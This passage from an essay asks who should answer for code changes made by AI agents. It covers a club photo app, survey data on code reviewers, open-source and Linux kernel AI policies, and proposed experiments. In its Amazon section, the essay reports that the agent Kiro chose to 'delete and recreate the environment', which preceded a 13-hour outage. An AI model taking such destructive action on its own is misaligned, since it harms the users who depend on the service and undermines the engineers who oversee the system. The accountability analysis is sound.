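An approver's knowledge is harder to judge, because they can understand every line of code without knowing what the requester wanted. An engineer reviewing the club's photo code might think committee members should be able to delete any photo, and approve code that allows it. If the committee had decided otherwise but nobody wrote that down, most of the blame should fall on the people who knew about the decision.

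People have the power to refuse only if they can use it without being punished. Randall predicts that signing off will end up with whoever is least able to say no. A company can check its records for signs of this. If a junior engineer has approved 1,000 changes in a row in about two minutes each, the company should ask what happened the last time someone in that job objected.

When one of these conditions is missing, part of the blame shifts to whoever could have supplied it. The approver may still deserve some, though an engineer who tells their manager that they can't keep up deserves less than one who silently approves unread code. The club's volunteer had time to read the deletion code, knew the rule and could have refused to merge, so the committee can fairly hold them responsible for failing to notice one way that photos could be deleted.

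### The dispute at Amazon

In early 2026, Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed publicly about whether AI tools had caused outages at the company. The argument began over a December 2025 interruption to Cost Explorer, which helps Amazon's cloud customers track their spending. According to the newspaper, the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let the AI tool Kiro make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed "user error", saying that someone had set up access permissions wrongly and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The company added mandatory peer review for production access.

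Amazon's retail website then failed for nearly six hours in March. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also reported a new rule that junior and mid-level engineers had to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on any AI-assisted change.

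Amazon replied that none of the recent incidents had involved AI-written code and that only one had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays the newspaper's report that someone removed the reference to AI from the briefing note before the meeting it was written for.

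Other leaked documents complicate the denial. NDTV, summarising a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day programme covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to document each change and have two people review it. If these requirements applied to every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI users while still requiring more approval for much of their work.

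The same documents link Amazon's AI assistant Q to a disruption on 2 March that lost 120,000 orders. They attribute a larger outage on 5 March, with 6.3 million lost orders, to a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. A rule requiring senior sign-off would not have helped there unless the software had enforced it.

Neither side has published enough to settle the cause. The journalists relied on internal documents. Amazon knows far more about its own systems, but it also sells Kiro. Nobody has published how often AI-assisted changes fail compared with other changes, so we can't conclude from this case that AI made outages more likely.

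It does show that who has to answer depends on which cause is chosen. Blaming "user error" directs attention to the engineer nearest the failure, as Elish would expect. But Amazon also admitted that its systems had let one team's mistake spread too far, and the people who designed and funded those systems should answer for that. Staffing is also in dispute. Several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents, but Amazon denied this.

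A senior engineer could have caught the bad advice only if they knew the wiki was out of date. Assigning someone to keep the wiki accurate might have prevented the mistake with less work. Amazon has an internal forum of the kind Bovens describes, a review process called Correction of Error that follows each incident. Outsiders see only the press statements, so they can't tell who has to answer questions in the review or what happens afterward.

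### What reviewers and open-source projects ask for

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 reviewers from 31 countries, who wanted a person to take responsibility for each change. In one of two papers on these reviewers, the researchers report that AI authorship wasn't in itself a reason to reject a pull request. Respondents cared whether the pull request had a limited scope, reasons that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automated checks, and a contributor who answered questions and would maintain the code after it was merged. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, a burden the researchers call *reviewability debt*.

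Their other paper compares agents' changes with people's. Unclear ownership was a reason for 29.3% of respondents to pause reviewing an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. Most respondents (64.9%) initially trusted AI-written changes less, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving them. Respondents paid less attention to the author's record and more to the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent. These answers support making the requester responsible for the first check, but they come from reviewers, who benefit when requesters do more of the work.

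The paper also cites interviews and simulated reviews by Alami and colleagues, who found that reviewing each other's work can turn individual responsibility into shared responsibility. An AI reviewer weakened this effect because it can't owe anything in return. But when two people share responsibility for the deletion code, each may assume the other will read it, and then neither does.

Open-source projects have begun to put such expectations into rules. Rahman and colleagues report that Hora and Robbes found policies on AI in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose them and 74% required human involvement. So about 87 of the 1,000 projects had an AI policy that required human involvement. The others may rely on older rules that already make contributors responsible for what they submit.

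Contributors to the Linux kernel must add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel's documentation forbids AI agents to add this line and requires the person who submits a change to review it and take full responsibility for it. This makes clear who must answer for the code but, like an approval, doesn't show how carefully they read it.

Rahman and colleagues also cite research by Chen and colleagues, in which projects that adopted AI policies had more disclosure and fuller discussion during review. Careful projects may be more likely to adopt a policy, so the policies may not have caused the difference.

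### What each arrangement needs from the task specification

Whoever answers for a change needs certain facts on record before the agent starts. The photo task shows how these differ.

| Who answers | What the specification should include | Example from the photo task |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Results they can check themselves | The secretary can add a photo from a phone without help |
| Independent reviewer | Reasons for unusual rules, and limits on scope | Committee members can't delete other people's photos, because the committee wants to ask the uploader first |
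| Manager | The level of risk, a named reviewer and time to review | An experienced programmer has an hour to read the deletion code |
| Maker of the agent | The exact instructions and permissions the agent received | The agent must not edit the route-map code, and a log records whether the block worked |

The club's issue already covers the requester's needs, but an outside reviewer would struggle with it because it gives the deletion rule without the committee's reason. It also doesn't name anyone to read the deletion code. The volunteer knows that this is their job, but in a company with twelve engineers, each might reasonably think it was someone else's.

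Agents also make choices after the requester has finished writing the task specification. If the pull request doesn't list the important ones, the approver answers for decisions they don't know about.

### What would show which works best

A company could test some of these arrangements by randomly assigning changes of similar risk to three groups. The requester alone would check the first group, an independent reviewer the second, and both the third. The company would then compare how many faults reached users, how much damage they did, and how much time each arrangement took.

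Randall recommends tracking such faults but warns that they are rare and hard to trace to a particular change. If 4% of changes caused failures under one arrangement and 2% under another, the company would need about 1,140 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If better agents reduced those rates to 0.4% and 0.2%, it would need about 11,700 in each group.

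Planting known faults would give an answer sooner. The company would need only about 90 planted faults in each group to distinguish reviewers who catch 50% of faults from those who catch 70%. Airport security teams test their screeners in a similar way. Randall worries that engineers will resent being tested this way, and the company would have to make sure that no planted fault reached users. Planted faults may also be easier to find than an agent's real mistakes.

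Neither test would show whether managers should answer for more. To test that, the company could judge some managers on failures and review time as well as the number of finished changes, introducing the new measure in different departments at different times. If managers then give reviewers more time and fewer faults get through, the incentive matters. If reviewers get more time but miss just as many faults, the company should next look at what the reviewers know about each task.
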